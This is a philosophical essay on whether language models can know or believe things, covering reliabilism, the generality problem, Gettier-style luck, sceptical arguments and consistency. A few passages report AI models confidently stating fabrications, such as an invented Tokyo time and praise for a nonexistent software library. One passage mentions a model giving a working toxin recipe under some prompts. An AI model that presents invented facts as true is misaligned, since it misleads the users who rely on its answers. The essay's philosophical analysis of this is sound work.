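Goldman (1979) gave reliabilism its best-known form in *What Is Justified Belief?*, arguing that whether a belief is justified depends on what caused it. In one of his examples, Humperdink has studied logic with a fraud, who teaches that any "or" statement with at least 40 parts is very probably true. Humperdink believes one such statement because of this rule. He doesn't notice that one of its parts is "I exist", which means he cannot believe the statement and be wrong. Even so, his belief is not justified, because the rule that led him to it is worthless.

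Goldman then compares the causes of justified and unjustified beliefs. We regard beliefs as unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning or hasty generalisation, which often lead to error, and as justified when they come from perception, memory or good reasoning, which mostly lead to truth. Justification also increases with reliability. Someone who has a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it in the distance, and beliefs formed from a good look are more often true. Goldman concludes that a belief is justified by the reliability of the process that produces it. The process need not be perfect, and he leaves the required success rate vague.

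On this theory, a believer need not be able to state a justification. People forget where they learned most of what they know, but Goldman considers a belief justified if the original evidence was good and memory has preserved the belief. A language model is in a similar position with much of what it learned in pre-training, since it can usually reproduce a fact without being able to identify the pages it came from.

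Memory cannot turn a false belief into a true one, so Goldman judges memory and reasoning by their *conditional* reliability, which is how often they produce true beliefs when they start from true ones. The beliefs they start from must also be justified. A model that repeats rumours from its training text is therefore not justified, however good its recall. Errors can also build up. If each of ten steps is right 95% of the time and one mistake spoils the result, the result is right only about 60% of the time. Goldman admits in a note that his principles would still count it as justified. An evaluator can avoid this problem by measuring how often the final answers are right.

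Reliabilism is practical for judging machines because an evaluator can measure accuracy from outside, without first settling whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. It also fits Craig's suggestion that people use the word "know" to identify reliable informants. A tourist looking for the garden needs the right city, and a chatbot that is nearly always right will provide it whether or not it can give reasons.

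A model must still meet the belief condition. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that models know facts such as the capital of France, that knowing is a kind of believing, and that models therefore have beliefs. But this argument can't help show that models know things, because it assumes that they do.

### Instrumental knowledge

Another way to meet the belief condition is to start from what models can do. The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities. They distinguish it from the "worldly" knowledge that people have, and discuss how models could acquire some of that too.

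One way to develop this idea is to treat knowledge as information that guides action. For the delivery chatbot, those actions might be answering a customer or rebooking a delivery. A tracking record in a database would not count as knowledge if the chatbot never used it, because the record would not guide any action.

Belief can also be instrumental, defined by its role in guiding action. A chatbot can have this kind of belief without any feeling of conviction. When it answers "Tuesday" and books the driver for Tuesday because of the tracking record, that information guides its actions as a belief would guide a human clerk's.

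A system's answers are then justified if it succeeds reliably in proper use, even if it can't defend them. The restriction to proper use is needed because almost anything fails when used for the wrong job. A delivery chatbot that gives bad advice about a rash may still know when packages will arrive, if it regularly gets arrival times right.

A false assumption can still guide action successfully. Sailors have long steered by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth. The method works very well, but nobody knows that the stars are on such a sphere, because they aren't. An account of propositional knowledge based on successful action must therefore also require truth. Piccinini and Hetherington, who defend a related view of knowledge as a kind of know-how, hold that a knower must be able to ground its representation of a fact in the fact itself and to use the representation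 to guide action when needed.

An account of this kind explains what it would take for a model to know something, but doesn't imply that today's models are reliable enough in every context. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reject Yildirim and Paul's whole project, partly because it treats models as agents. Even for those who accept it, whether a model is reliable depends heavily on what counts as proper use. A company could make its chatbot look perfectly reliable by defining its proper use as answering only the questions it gets right.

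### Reliable at what?

Goldman noticed a version of this difficulty himself, and philosophers now call it the generality problem. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and comes to believe that there is one near the house. The process that produced her belief happened only once, so it has no success rate. Only repeatable types of process have one, and this process belongs to many types, including using her eyes, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. The last of these is usually unreliable, although here the obstruction is a window. Reliabilism can't be applied to Smith's belief until someone specifies which type matters.

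The same thing happens with a model's test scores. Suppose a model scores 97% on capital cities, 62% on the founding dates of small towns and 88% on the geography test as a whole. It correctly answers that Harrow Creek, a town made up for this example, was founded in 1871. Does it know the date? Further testing shows that the model gets 92% of dates right for the two-fifths of towns that have a detailed local history online, and 42% for the rest. Harrow Creek has such a history. Suppose also that a process must be right at least 85% of the time to produce knowledge.

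| Description of the process | Success rate | Does the model know the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering geography questions | 88% | yes |
| Dating small towns | 62% | no |
| Dating small towns with a detailed local history online | 92% | yes |
| Answering this exact question at temperature 0 | about 100% | yes |

The 88% is the easiest figure to reject, because it depends on the mix of questions. If the test covers only capitals and founding dates, about 74% of the questions must be about capitals to produce that score. With equal numbers of each, the same model would score 79.5% and would no longer count as knowing the date, although none of its answers had changed.

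The narrowest description of the process is no better. At temperature 0, a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same wording, so "answering this exact question" is almost always right or almost always wrong. Any true answer would then count as reliable, including a lucky guess. Conee and Feldman make the same point with the example of Jones, who thinks nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elms have leaves that look exactly like this one, the process of judging from such a leaf that a tree is an elm never fails, but Jones still doesn't know that the tree is an elm.

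Conee and Feldman require a general rule for choosing the description. Picking whichever one gives the right verdict in each case would be like explaining horse races by saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins. The rule must also give plausible verdicts without borrowing another theory of justification. A reliabilist could say, for example, that the only two relevant processes are believing on adequate evidence and believing on inadequate evidence, but then evidence alone would determine which beliefs are justified. Conee and Feldman think the prospects for finding such a rule are "worse than bleak".

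Reliabilists have since proposed several rules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys. Erik Olsson suggests using the descriptions that ordinary people choose. In experiments from the 1970s, people naming pictured objects overwhelmingly preferred middle-level words such as "dog" to "animal" or "labrador". Later work found similar agreement when people described how characters in film clips had reached their conclusions. But for a chatbot, the ordinary description might be "it learned that in training", which covers both the capitals and the founding dates.

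James Beebe's rule is more useful for testing models. The tester starts with a broad class of cases and divides it whenever doing so changes the success rate. Geography questions, for example, might be divided into those about capitals and those about founding dates, and the founding dates into those of towns with and without detailed histories. The process stops when no further division changes the rate. Critics reply that the rule either fails to pick out a single class or ends up treating every true belief as reliable, because dividing the answers into right and wrong ones changes the success rate most.

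An evaluator can prevent that collapse by using only features they can check without the answer key, such as whether a town has a local history online. Jack Lyons's version also includes conditions that affect processing, such as the lighting when someone looks at an object. For a model, these might include the language of the question and whether search is switched on. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) gives a reason to treat the model with search as a different case. The sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" is well supported when it comes from a calibrated instrument whose errors would show up, but poorly supported when a text-only system produces it because such numbers fit the genre.

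Narrower classes also leave fewer questions to test. If the model gets 23 out of 25 right, its score is 92%, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 98%. Success rates also change over time. Weather forecasts are better than they were twenty years ago, so a belief based on a forecast is better supported now. A model's success rate can instead fall. Reynolds points out that once training is fixed, new events cannot affect the model's answers unless a tool or document supplies information about them. A model that was 97% accurate on the names of mayors last year may be much less accurate after an election.

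Goldman later replied that we can judge reliability without a complete theory of process types. If Geraldine regularly sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots, her friend Henry can tell that she has a reliable technique even if he can't describe it. This is a good defence of calling the model reliable at geography. It doesn't settle whether the model is reliable about the founding date, because Henry has watched only one kind of shot and could infer little from it about Geraldine's chances from the other end of the court.

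Reliability is still useful despite the generality problem, but a score alone cannot show that a model knows a particular fact. For Harrow Creek, the best available figure is the 92% for towns like it. If the town had no detailed local history, the relevant figure would be 42%, and the model would not know the date even though its answer was right.

### Right by accident

Suppose a careful local historian misread a faded register and wrote that Harrow Creek dates from 1817. The typist who put the history online accidentally swapped two digits and produced 1871, which is the right year. Other websites copied it, and the model learned it in pre-training. The model's answer is true, and learning dates from detailed local histories gives the right answer 92% of the time. Yet it seems wrong to say that the model knows the date, since its answer is right only because two mistakes cancelled out.

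Goldman's theory excludes some cases like this, since it requires a belief's history to be sound, not just the final step. But he limits the process, with some hesitation, to events inside the believer, and the typist is outside the model. In 2010 Sanford Goldberg proposed extending the process to include the person who supplied the information. The problem remains even then, because historians and typists are usually reliable, and these two made rare mistakes. Goldman accepts that knowledge requires something beyond justified true belief, as Gettier's cases suggest, so he doesn't claim that reliable true belief is enough.

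One candidate for the missing requirement is safety. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, its main defenders are Timothy Williamson, Duncan Pritchard and Ernest Sosa, who hold that S knows p only if S could not easily have believed p falsely. Pritchard's 2005 version, which *Knowledge Under Threat* (2012) quotes, requires the belief to be true in nearly all nearby possible worlds where the believer forms it in the same way. A nearby possible world is a way things could have gone that differs only slightly from how they actually went.

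Taken literally, this condition does not exclude the Harrow Creek case. If the typist had made no slip, the town would still date from 1871, so a belief in that date would still be true. The model would instead have falsely believed that the town dates from 1817. Mathematics raises the same problem, since a true sum could not have been false, however badly someone worked it out. A defender of safety can respond by considering every answer that the same method could easily have produced. These include "1817", so the model's belief is not safe.

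Safety is a local kind of reliability that concerns a particular case and its close neighbours, whereas process reliability covers all or many uses of a method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Goldman's 1986 account of knowledge combined the two. Combining them makes sense because an answer can have one without the other. The model's method is reliable across well-documented towns, but its answer about Harrow Creek is unsafe. An answer about a town in the 42% group, on the other hand, could be safe if the model happened to learn it from one excellent source that would have been hard to get wrong.

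An answer can also be very likely to be true without being safe. In a lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner, a ticket holder who believes her ticket will lose is almost certainly right. Pritchard holds that she doesn't know it, because very little would have to change for the ticket to win. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* (2022) disputes whether thinking about possible worlds is any better than thinking about probabilities. The question is less abstract for language models, since sampling works like a lottery. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.999, about one draw in a thousand will produce something else. Anyone who doesn't count such an answer as safe will have to deny knowledge to almost any model that uses sampling. Pritchard's phrase "nearly all, if not all" seems to leave room for a small risk.

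Resampling directly explores nearby cases in which only the draw differs. If a model answers "1871" on some draws and "1817" on others, its right answers could easily have been wrong. Agreement across draws is weaker evidence that an answer is reliable, because even with a 14% chance of a different answer on each draw, about one in 20 sets of 20 draws would agree completely. Resampling at temperature 0 reveals very little, because it removes most of the variation the test is meant to explore.

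Rewording the question tests a different set of nearby cases, in which the user phrases it differently. The instability that Faghih and colleagues found suggests that this test would expose many unsafe answers. But it raises the generality problem again, because someone has to decide whether a model that answers a differently worded question is still using the same method.

Neither test can detect what is wrong in the Harrow Creek case. The model may answer "1871" every time it is sampled, however the question is worded, because all its sources contain the same typing error. The near miss happened years before training, and both tests leave the training text and the weights unchanged. To find it, an evaluator would have to trace the date back through the websites to the historian and the register. Tracing is easier when a chatbot answers from documents it has just retrieved, because the evaluator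 can inspect, replace or remove them and ask the question again.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) suggests designing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, to prevent accidental success. An agent may treat text it generated earlier as an observation. The paper proposes keeping observations, calculations and generated text separate, so that the agent cannot use its own guesses to support those same guesses. This would prevent one common kind of false support, but the claim that it excludes the conditions for Gettier cases is too strong. In the earlier example of the delivery scanner that logged a stranger's package, the scan was a genuine observation and the chatbot was still right by accident.

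Succeeding by luck is also different from explaining a success badly. Chacón Sartori borrows Sosa's distinction between *accurate* performance, which succeeds, and *apt* performance, which succeeds because of competence. He treats a model's correct actions as lucky when its explanations of them are wrong. A reliabilist could disagree. If a model chooses the best settings for a program 95 times out of 100 but explains its choices badly, its success is hardly a coincidence. It may be using one process to choose and a much worse one to explain.

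### What happens to the four properties

On the simple reliabilist account, consistency, calibration and responsiveness to counterevidence are not separate requirements for knowledge. Justification is still required, but it is defined as reliability, so the system does not need reasons it can state. Critics object that a perfectly reliable clairvoyant with no reasons for her beliefs would not have knowledge.

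Testing a system's consistency can reveal an upper limit on its reliability, even when nobody has the answer key. Suppose an evaluator asks each question in two ways, each question has only one right answer, and the model's two answers conflict on 20% of the questions. At least one answer in each conflicting pair must be wrong, so the model's average accuracy across both wordings is at most 90%. Consistent answers don't establish reliability, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

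Showing that a model's answers are usually true requires an independent source, not just agreement among the answers. Relying on agreement alone would repeat the mistake of Roxanne, a driver in an example Jonathan Vogel gave in 2000. She believes whatever her fuel gauge indicates and counts each reading as another success for the gauge, so her check could never reveal a fault. Comparing a model's answers is a better check, because they might conflict, but it still doesn't show that they are usually true.

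Calibration helps with the generality problem. If the model is right about 95% of the dates it gives with 95% confidence and about half of those it gives with 50% confidence, the evaluator can group its answers by confidence. This may separate reliable answers from unreliable ones better than grouping them by whether a local history exists. A badly calibrated model can be just as accurate, but the evaluator then needs another way to tell its reliable answers from its unreliable ones.

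Goldman's own theory also requires responsiveness to counterevidence. He imagines that Jones's parents, whom Jones has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia when he was seven and that his memories of that age are fabrications. Jones continues to believe the memories anyway, and they are genuine. Goldman judges that Jones is no longer justified in believing them, even though memory is a reliable process. He therefore adds that a belief is justified only if the believer has no other reliable process available that would have led him to give it up.

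Goldman means using evidence the believer already has, not gathering more. A delivery chatbot would fail this requirement if it ignored a delay notice in its prompt, but not if it never received the notice. Other reliabilists prefer to redescribe the process instead of adding a requirement. They can describe the chatbot's process as reading tracking data while disregarding a delay notice, which is a much less reliable way to predict a package's arrival than simply reading tracking data.

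## The view that language models know nothing

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that language models know nothing because knowledge requires something they lack, such as agency, belief or concern for the truth. On this view, a model could answer every exam question correctly and still know no more than a printed answer key does. Evaluators who measure how often a model is right assume, by contrast, that a high enough score could be evidence of knowledge.

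People who hold this view disagree about what language models lack. A better system might acquire some of the things they name, but others are defined so that no AI system could have them.

### Tools and their users

In their reply to Yildirim and Paul, Goddu and colleagues compare language models to maps. People need knowledge to draw or use a map, but the map itself knows nothing. They argue that a language model is likewise a tool that people build for their own purposes. It performs its users' tasks and has none of its own, and its answers are true or relevant only by its users' standards.

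This argument assumes that only agents can know things and that tools are not agents. Better performance can't affect it, because a more accurate tool, such as a map, is still a tool. But being a tool doesn't obviously prevent something from knowing things. A shepherd uses a sheepdog as a tool, and the dog knows where the sheep are. Goddu and colleagues could reply that the dog, unlike the model, also has purposes of its own. The argument would then depend on purposes, and they would need to show that something without purposes can't know where a garden is.

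Goddu and colleagues' second argument is that no amount of prediction can provide causal understanding, which people develop by acting and seeing the effects. Suppose someone sees coloured lights on a wall, always in the order green, yellow, red. The viewer can predict the next colour without realising that a traffic light outside produces the sequence or knowing what would change it.

Even if this is right, it doesn't follow that models know nothing. The viewer lacks causal understanding but still knows that green comes after red. The argument also works best against a system that only observes. A model that edits a program and reruns it gets feedback on the difference its edit made, such as whether an error has gone. Goddu and colleagues would deny that the model had *done* anything, but they would then be relying on their first argument.

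### The bare model and the system around it

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines Alice asking her friend Bob and a chatbot which country is south of Rwanda. Both answer Burundi. Bob could check his answer by looking at a map or asking someone else. The chatbot is built around what Shanahan calls a "bare-bones" model, which only computes which words are likely to come next. Knowing which word usually completes a sentence about Rwanda's southern neighbour is different from knowing which country that neighbour is. Similarly, someone can know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" is not a statement that anyone could know to be true.

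Shanahan accepts that a bare model "encodes" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but holds that a system must be able to update its beliefs in response to evidence from the world to have beliefs about the world. This is a requirement for having any beliefs at all, so a system cannot meet it by giving a single correct answer.

New abilities might change Shanahan's verdict, but higher exam scores or flawless conversation would not. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that the earlier claim was about when the word "belief" is appropriate, not about what models can never have. A simple chatbot can't look to see whether a pot is full of water. The word needs fewer caveats for a system that takes in images, fewer still for one that fetches web pages or runs code, and fewest for one that controls a robot. Many of today's assistants can already search the web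 and run code, so Shanahan's argument applies less strongly to them than to the chatbots of 2022.

Adding a camera is not enough by itself to give a language model knowledge. As Shanahan points out, a model that labels a photograph "dog" may be responding to the kennel in the background. A tester can check this by removing the kennel, or by keeping it and removing the dog. So on this version of the view, some kinds of performance count as evidence of knowledge.

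### Belief, judgment and concern for truth

Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) argue in *The Epistemological AI Turn* that knowledge requires belief, which they define as a mental state that only humans and some animals have. In their view, machines have no mental states, so it is a category mistake to say that machines know things. They suggest calling the output of language models "knowledgeS", for simulated knowledge.

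The conclusion of this argument follows from the definition, so no performance could count against it. For the same reason, the argument gives little help in deciding whether the definition is right. Krzanowski and Lipińska concede that reliabilism "opens the door" to knowledge in machines, but they do not assess that theory. Grzankowski and colleagues describe the general difficulty with definitions based on humans. People usually feel some discomfort when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but this discomfort might be part of belief itself or might only accompany belief in humans. Such a definition therefore needs an argument for each feature it includes.

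Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that language models lack judgment. They compare human and machine processing at seven stages, from taking in information to weighing values, and find a fundamental difference at each. They describe text generation as a random walk through a network of tokens, in which nothing inside the system separates true continuations from false ones. They argue that larger models estimate the probabilities better but still generate text in the same way, and that search tools make a system more convincing without bringing it closer to knowledge.

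The claim that nothing inside a language model separates true from false is about how models work, so evidence could count against it even if exam scores can't. Describing the output as a random walk leaves out how the model computes the probabilities at each step, so it doesn't settle whether the claim is true. A chess game can also be described as a path through a network of positions, but that description doesn't show whether the players think. The pattern for truth that Marks and Tegmark reported is some evidence, though not conclusive, that models do separate true from false internally.

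*The Polite Liar* argues that language models lack concern for truth. It applies Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who must track the truth to hide it, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is. Human raters tend to prefer complete and confident answers to admissions of ignorance, and post-training rewards what raters prefer. In one of the paper's examples, from 2024, a model without a clock reported that it was 3:47 PM in Tokyo. When the user objected, the model admitted that it could not know the time.

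*The Polite Liar* also denies that models have beliefs, but its main argument is about a training method that developers could change, and it recommends rewarding justified confidence. Its description of training as rewarding indifference to truth fits some methods better than others. It does not fit, for example, when a developer rewards a model only if its program passes the tests or its sum is correct.

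In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make the more radical claim that the models' sentences have no meaning. Whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what the speaker intends. They argue that all language depends on intentions in this way and that models don't have the right ones. If they are right, then when a tourist asks where Kirstenbosch is and a chatbot answers "Cape Town", the answer does not express a belief or anything else. Fluent text can't refute them, because their case rests on how models learn and process information. Yet they accept that people can gain knowledge from these outputs, so the tourist could still learn where Kirstenbosch is.

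*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) makes the most limited claim. It defines an epistemic agent as a participant whose reasoning carries independent weight in a group's discussion. Models follow the procedures of good discussion, but their results are inconsistent and their contributions lack diversity. The paper concludes that people should not treat them as epistemic agents until the models overcome these problems.

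### From answering questions to having beliefs

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reason in the opposite direction. They start with what anyone can observe when using ChatGPT and argue in steps:

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them.
2. If something can be relied on to give correct answers to varied questions about a subject, it knows things about that subject.
3. Anything that knows things also believes them.

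Further steps in the argument lead from answering to action, from action to intentions and goals, and finally to the conclusion that language models are full linguistic and cognitive agents.

Cappelen and Dever treat the steps as good evidence, not as definitions. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we have good reason to think he is the murderer, even though he could be innocent. Similarly, correct answers are good evidence of knowledge even if a mindless system could produce them. Teachers rely on this inference when they set exams. Anyone who accepts it for students but rejects it for chatbots needs to explain the difference.

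Cappelen and Dever reply in three ways when a critic says that models lack something. They may argue that it isn't needed, often because some humans lack it too, or that models have it in an unfamiliar form. They may also treat evidence that models know things as evidence that models have whatever knowledge requires. Suppose a detective has Smith's signed confession to a shooting, and someone objects that the murderer must have owned a gun. Unless there is strong evidence that Smith had no gun, the detective should conclude that he had one. Similarly, if knowledge requires belief and there is good evidence that ChatGPT knows things, we should conclude that it has beliefs.

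This third reply is only as strong as the first step of the argument. Goddu and colleagues are more confident that a language model is not an agent than that it understands questions. They can accept every inference in the argument and reason backwards, concluding that because the model has no agency, it doesn't really answer questions. They can also object that people only observe text appearing on a screen, and that calling this "answering" already assumes a mind.

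Shanahan requires a believer to update on evidence. Cappelen and Dever reply that many dogmatic people have beliefs, and that ChatGPT does update. They told it about a bag of 1,000 marbles, 999 large and red and one small and blue, and it was 99.9% confident that a marble drawn at random was red. When they added that the drawn marble was small, its confidence fell to 0%. Shanahan could object that the chatbot had only read about a bag, not examined one. Cappelen and Dever answer that being told things is a way of learning about the world, and is how most people learned where Burundi is.

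### Can a model have justification?

Another objection is that a model has no senses and therefore no evidence, so its beliefs cannot be justified. Cappelen and Dever reply first that ChatGPT often gives good reasons. When they asked it whether the Velvet Underground influenced punk, it described the band's abrasive sound and taboo subjects, and named punk bands the group had inspired.

ChatGPT can answer that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia without offering any reasons. Cappelen and Dever think it is too simple to say that the training text told it so, because the model did not yet understand English during training, and nobody can be told something in a language they don't understand. They suggest instead that the model's inclination to continue a text in a certain way serves as its evidence for the answer. They compare it with an English speaker's feeling that a sentence is ungrammatical,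 which is good evidence even if the speaker can't state the rule. They admit that differences between how the model and the speaker were trained might matter.

One important weakness of the comparison is that speakers' shared sense of what is grammatical helps to determine what *is* grammatical, while no model's inclinations help to determine which city is the capital of Mongolia. Their account also uses the same inclination to explain both why the model believes something and what supports the belief, so every belief would have some support. *The Polite Liar* describes a coding assistant that praised the speed of "FastJSON", a software library that does not exist. The assistant's inclination to write this would count as evidence, just as a model's inclination to write "Ulaanbaatar" would. The obvious way to separate the two cases is to add that inclinations about capitals are usually right,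 which amounts to reliabilism.

The argument is also too general for some evaluation purposes. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that a model knows some things about geography, not that it knows when Harrow Creek was founded.

### Does "just predicting tokens" explain belief away?

Many sceptics argue that we need not suppose a language model believes anything, because next-word prediction explains everything it does. Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for this kind of debunking argument. The first is that the explanation in terms of prediction must compete with one in terms of belief. We can explain why a woman walks to the kitchen by describing her nerve cells or by saying that she wants coffee, and most people accept both. A sceptic must therefore explain why a description of a model's computations rules out beliefs when a description of a brain does not.

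The second condition is that the debunking explanation must be better. It is simpler, since it doesn't mention beliefs, but simplicity decides between explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. "It predicted the next token" fits any output, so it doesn't help predict what the model will do. "It knows that Kirstenbosch is in Cape Town" does help, because it suggests that the model will recommend a flight to Cape Town to someone who wants to visit the garden.

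Grzankowski and colleagues think debunking does work in some cases. When a model reports conscious experiences, the many similar reports in its training text are probably a sufficient explanation. They recommend attributing knowledge and beliefs to models unless there is evidence against it, but being much more cautious about consciousness. This compromise assumes that belief is an undemanding state, which Krzanowski and Lipińska deny. Millière and Buckner observe in their survey that such background assumptions determine what each side accepts as evidence.

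### What experiments show about belief

For those who think experiments can help, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) divides the question into whether models represent the world internally and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

One of the main examples used against this view is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. A probe could read from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The probe itself might have worked out the board from the moves, so the researchers also altered the activations to represent a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. This is good evidence that learning to predict sequences can produce a representation of what the sequences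 describe, although an Othello board is much simpler than what most text describes.

Beliefs guide action towards goals, so a model has beliefs only if its behaviour is stable enough for goals and beliefs to explain it. Goldstein and Levinstein find that models' behaviour in games suggests it might be this stable, but they consider the evidence inconclusive.

More recent work gives somewhat stronger support for attributing beliefs to language models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether doing so helps an observer predict a model's choices in decision problems. It finds that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of their beliefs, especially for highly capable models. But *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research suggesting that models can't report degrees of belief that obey the basic axioms of probability. The first result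 gives some support to interpretationists who attribute beliefs to models, since they hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its actions well enough. It would not persuade Goddu and colleagues, who deny that a model acts at all.

Millière and Buckner add that a real representation must be capable of being wrong, so there must be something it is *supposed* to represent. Pre-training seems to give a model's internal states the function of predicting text rather than tracking the world. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training on human preferences can give them the function of tracking the world. *The Polite Liar* claims that the same training teaches indifference to truth. Part of this disagreement is about what raters reward, which researchers could investigate.

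### Judging the answers alone

*The Polite Liar* proposes judging whether a model's answers are warranted without attributing any mental state to the model, so an auditor can assess them without first settling whether models know anything. If a delivery chatbot says a package will arrive on Tuesday, for example, the auditor can check whether the information available to the chatbot supports that answer.

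*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) develops a measure that combines three scores, all based on observable behaviour, for how well a model holds back from answering when it should and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The measure distinguishes a model that invents a drug dose from one that says it has no reliable information, which right-or-wrong grading does not.

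An auditor who takes this approach can certify how often a model answers a specified kind of question correctly, how often the documents it cites exist and support what it says, and how often it declines to answer when it has no support. Goddu and colleagues could accept such a certificate, since certifying that a map is accurate does not imply that the map knows anything. The certificate would also be useful to the public if people can gain knowledge from a model's outputs, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept.

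On this view, an auditor must not state in a certificate that a model knows or believes anything, or that it lied or hid what it knew, since lying and hiding both require the model to have known or believed something other than what it said. If a model gives a useless recipe for a toxin under one prompt and a working recipe under another, the auditor can report both results and the prompts that produced them, but not that the model was concealing its knowledge the first time. The auditor also can't predict success on new questions by saying that the model "knows geography", and has to base that prediction on a representative sample of geography questions.

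The auditor also needs evidence from outside the models. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* warns that when one model judges whether another's text is well supported, the evaluation can serve as its own justification.

Finally, an auditor who leaves out belief still has to decide what counts as support. This is easy for a delivery chatbot with tracking data in its prompt, but when a model answers from its weights, there is no document to inspect. The auditor can count a good record on similar questions as support, as a reliabilist would, or call the answer unsupported however often such answers turn out to be right.

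## Must a knower be consistent?

An auditor can compare a system's answers with one another without deciding whether the system has beliefs, and often without knowing the right answers. That makes consistency easy to test, but the word covers several different demands. For a chatbot that answers that Kirstenbosch is in Cape Town, there are four:

- *Stability:* it gives the same answer whatever the wording of the question.
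- *Non-contradiction:* it does not also assert that Kirstenbosch is not in Cape Town.
- *Acceptance of consequences:* it accepts what follows from its answer, for example that Kirstenbosch is in South Africa.
- *Overall consistency:* everything it believes, on every subject, could be true at once.

A chatbot can be unstable without contradicting itself, for example if it answers a question in its usual wording but says "I don't know" when the wording is unusual.

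### Beliefs need other beliefs

Some consistency seems necessary for having a belief at all. Sartwell replied to the lucky guesser case that no belief stands in isolation, and Donald Davidson argued similarly that a belief gets its content from its connections with other beliefs. Suppose a chatbot says that the Kirstenbosch garden is in Cape Town but, when questioned further, describes Kirstenbosch as a footballer and Cape Town as a cheese. It has learned to pair the two names, but it is hard to say what it believes about the garden.

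Davidson's argument requires a network of beliefs, but it doesn't single out any particular connection. Someone who thinks that Cape Town is in Kenya can still believe, and perhaps know, that Kirstenbosch is in Cape Town. The beliefs also don't have to form an orderly system with a stable ranking of which to give up first. Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, tested whether models treat core knowledge, such as common sense, as harder to revise than peripheral knowledge. The models avoided revising the core when they explained a situation, but they did not distinguish the two in tasks on revision and argument, so they lacked a stable ranking.

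### The preface paradox

Overall consistency is too much to ask of a knower, as an everyday example from *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) illustrates. An author believes every statement in her new book. Readers found mistakes in her earlier books, so she writes in the preface that this one must contain some too. Each belief is reasonable, but they can't all be true, because if every statement in the book is true, the preface is wrong.

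Suppose the book makes 200 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true. The probability that all of them are true is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

The author should therefore be about 87% confident that the book contains at least one error. If she dropped that belief to make the rest consistent, she would be ignoring good evidence. Her credences don't conflict, since the laws of probability allow 0.99 in each claim and 0.87 in "there is an error somewhere". Her beliefs become inconsistent only if she outright believes everything that is likely enough.

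Makinson tentatively concludes that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set of them is not. He admits that she must then change her beliefs if she wants a rational set, which is perhaps unwelcome. But people know facts one at a time. If two of the 200 claims are false, the author doesn't know those two, but it would be odd to say that she doesn't know the other 198 because of a sentence in the preface. Hardly anyone would know anything if knowledge required overall consistency.

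### Accepting what follows

Closure is the principle that whoever knows a proposition also knows, or can come to know, what follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle* (2001) begins with the simplest version:

If S knows p, and p entails q, then S knows q.

This is false, because people overlook consequences. Someone can know the axioms of geometry without knowing every theorem. A more careful version covers only the consequences that S actually draws:

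If S knows both p and that q follows from p, and believes q for that reason, then S also knows q.

Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick rejected even the careful version. In Dretske's example, you see a zebra in a zoo pen marked "zebra". If it weren't a zebra, the pen might be empty or contain an aardvark, and you wouldn't believe you were looking at a zebra. Your belief therefore meets the tracking condition. That the animal is a zebra entails that it isn't a mule cleverly disguised by the zoo. But if it were a disguised mule, you would still believe that it wasn't. On a tracking theory, then, you know that it is a zebra but not that it isn't a disguised mule.

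Many philosophers take this result as a reason to reject the tracking theory instead. Saul Kripke raised a sharper case against it. A driver sees a real red barn in an area with many fake barns, all of them blue. If there were no red barn in front of her, she wouldn't believe that there was one. But if there were no barn there, she might mistake a blue fake for one. The simple tracking condition therefore implies that she knows that there is a red barn but not that there is a barn. Nozick's fuller version avoids this by considering only beliefs formed by the same method. Defenders of closure prefer a condition closer to safety, which requires that if you have the evidence you do, p is true. Evidence that meets this condition for "it is a zebra" also meets it for everything that follows from it, including "it is not a disguised mule".

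The careful version covers only what follows from a single known fact. Extending it to conclusions drawn from many known facts brings back the preface paradox. Suppose the author was lucky and knows all 200 claims in her book. She could then deduce that everything in the book is true, and under the extended principle she would know that too, although it was only 13% likely. Small risks of error add up, so a system that knows each of many facts may still not know a conclusion that depends on all of them.

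Philosophers on both sides can agree that a knower may fail to notice a consequence of what it knows. Denying such a consequence is more serious. If a chatbot answers that Kirstenbosch is in Cape Town but not in South Africa, either it doesn't firmly believe the first answer or it doesn't know which country Cape Town is in. A tester has to ask another question to find out which.

### Conflicting beliefs in different settings

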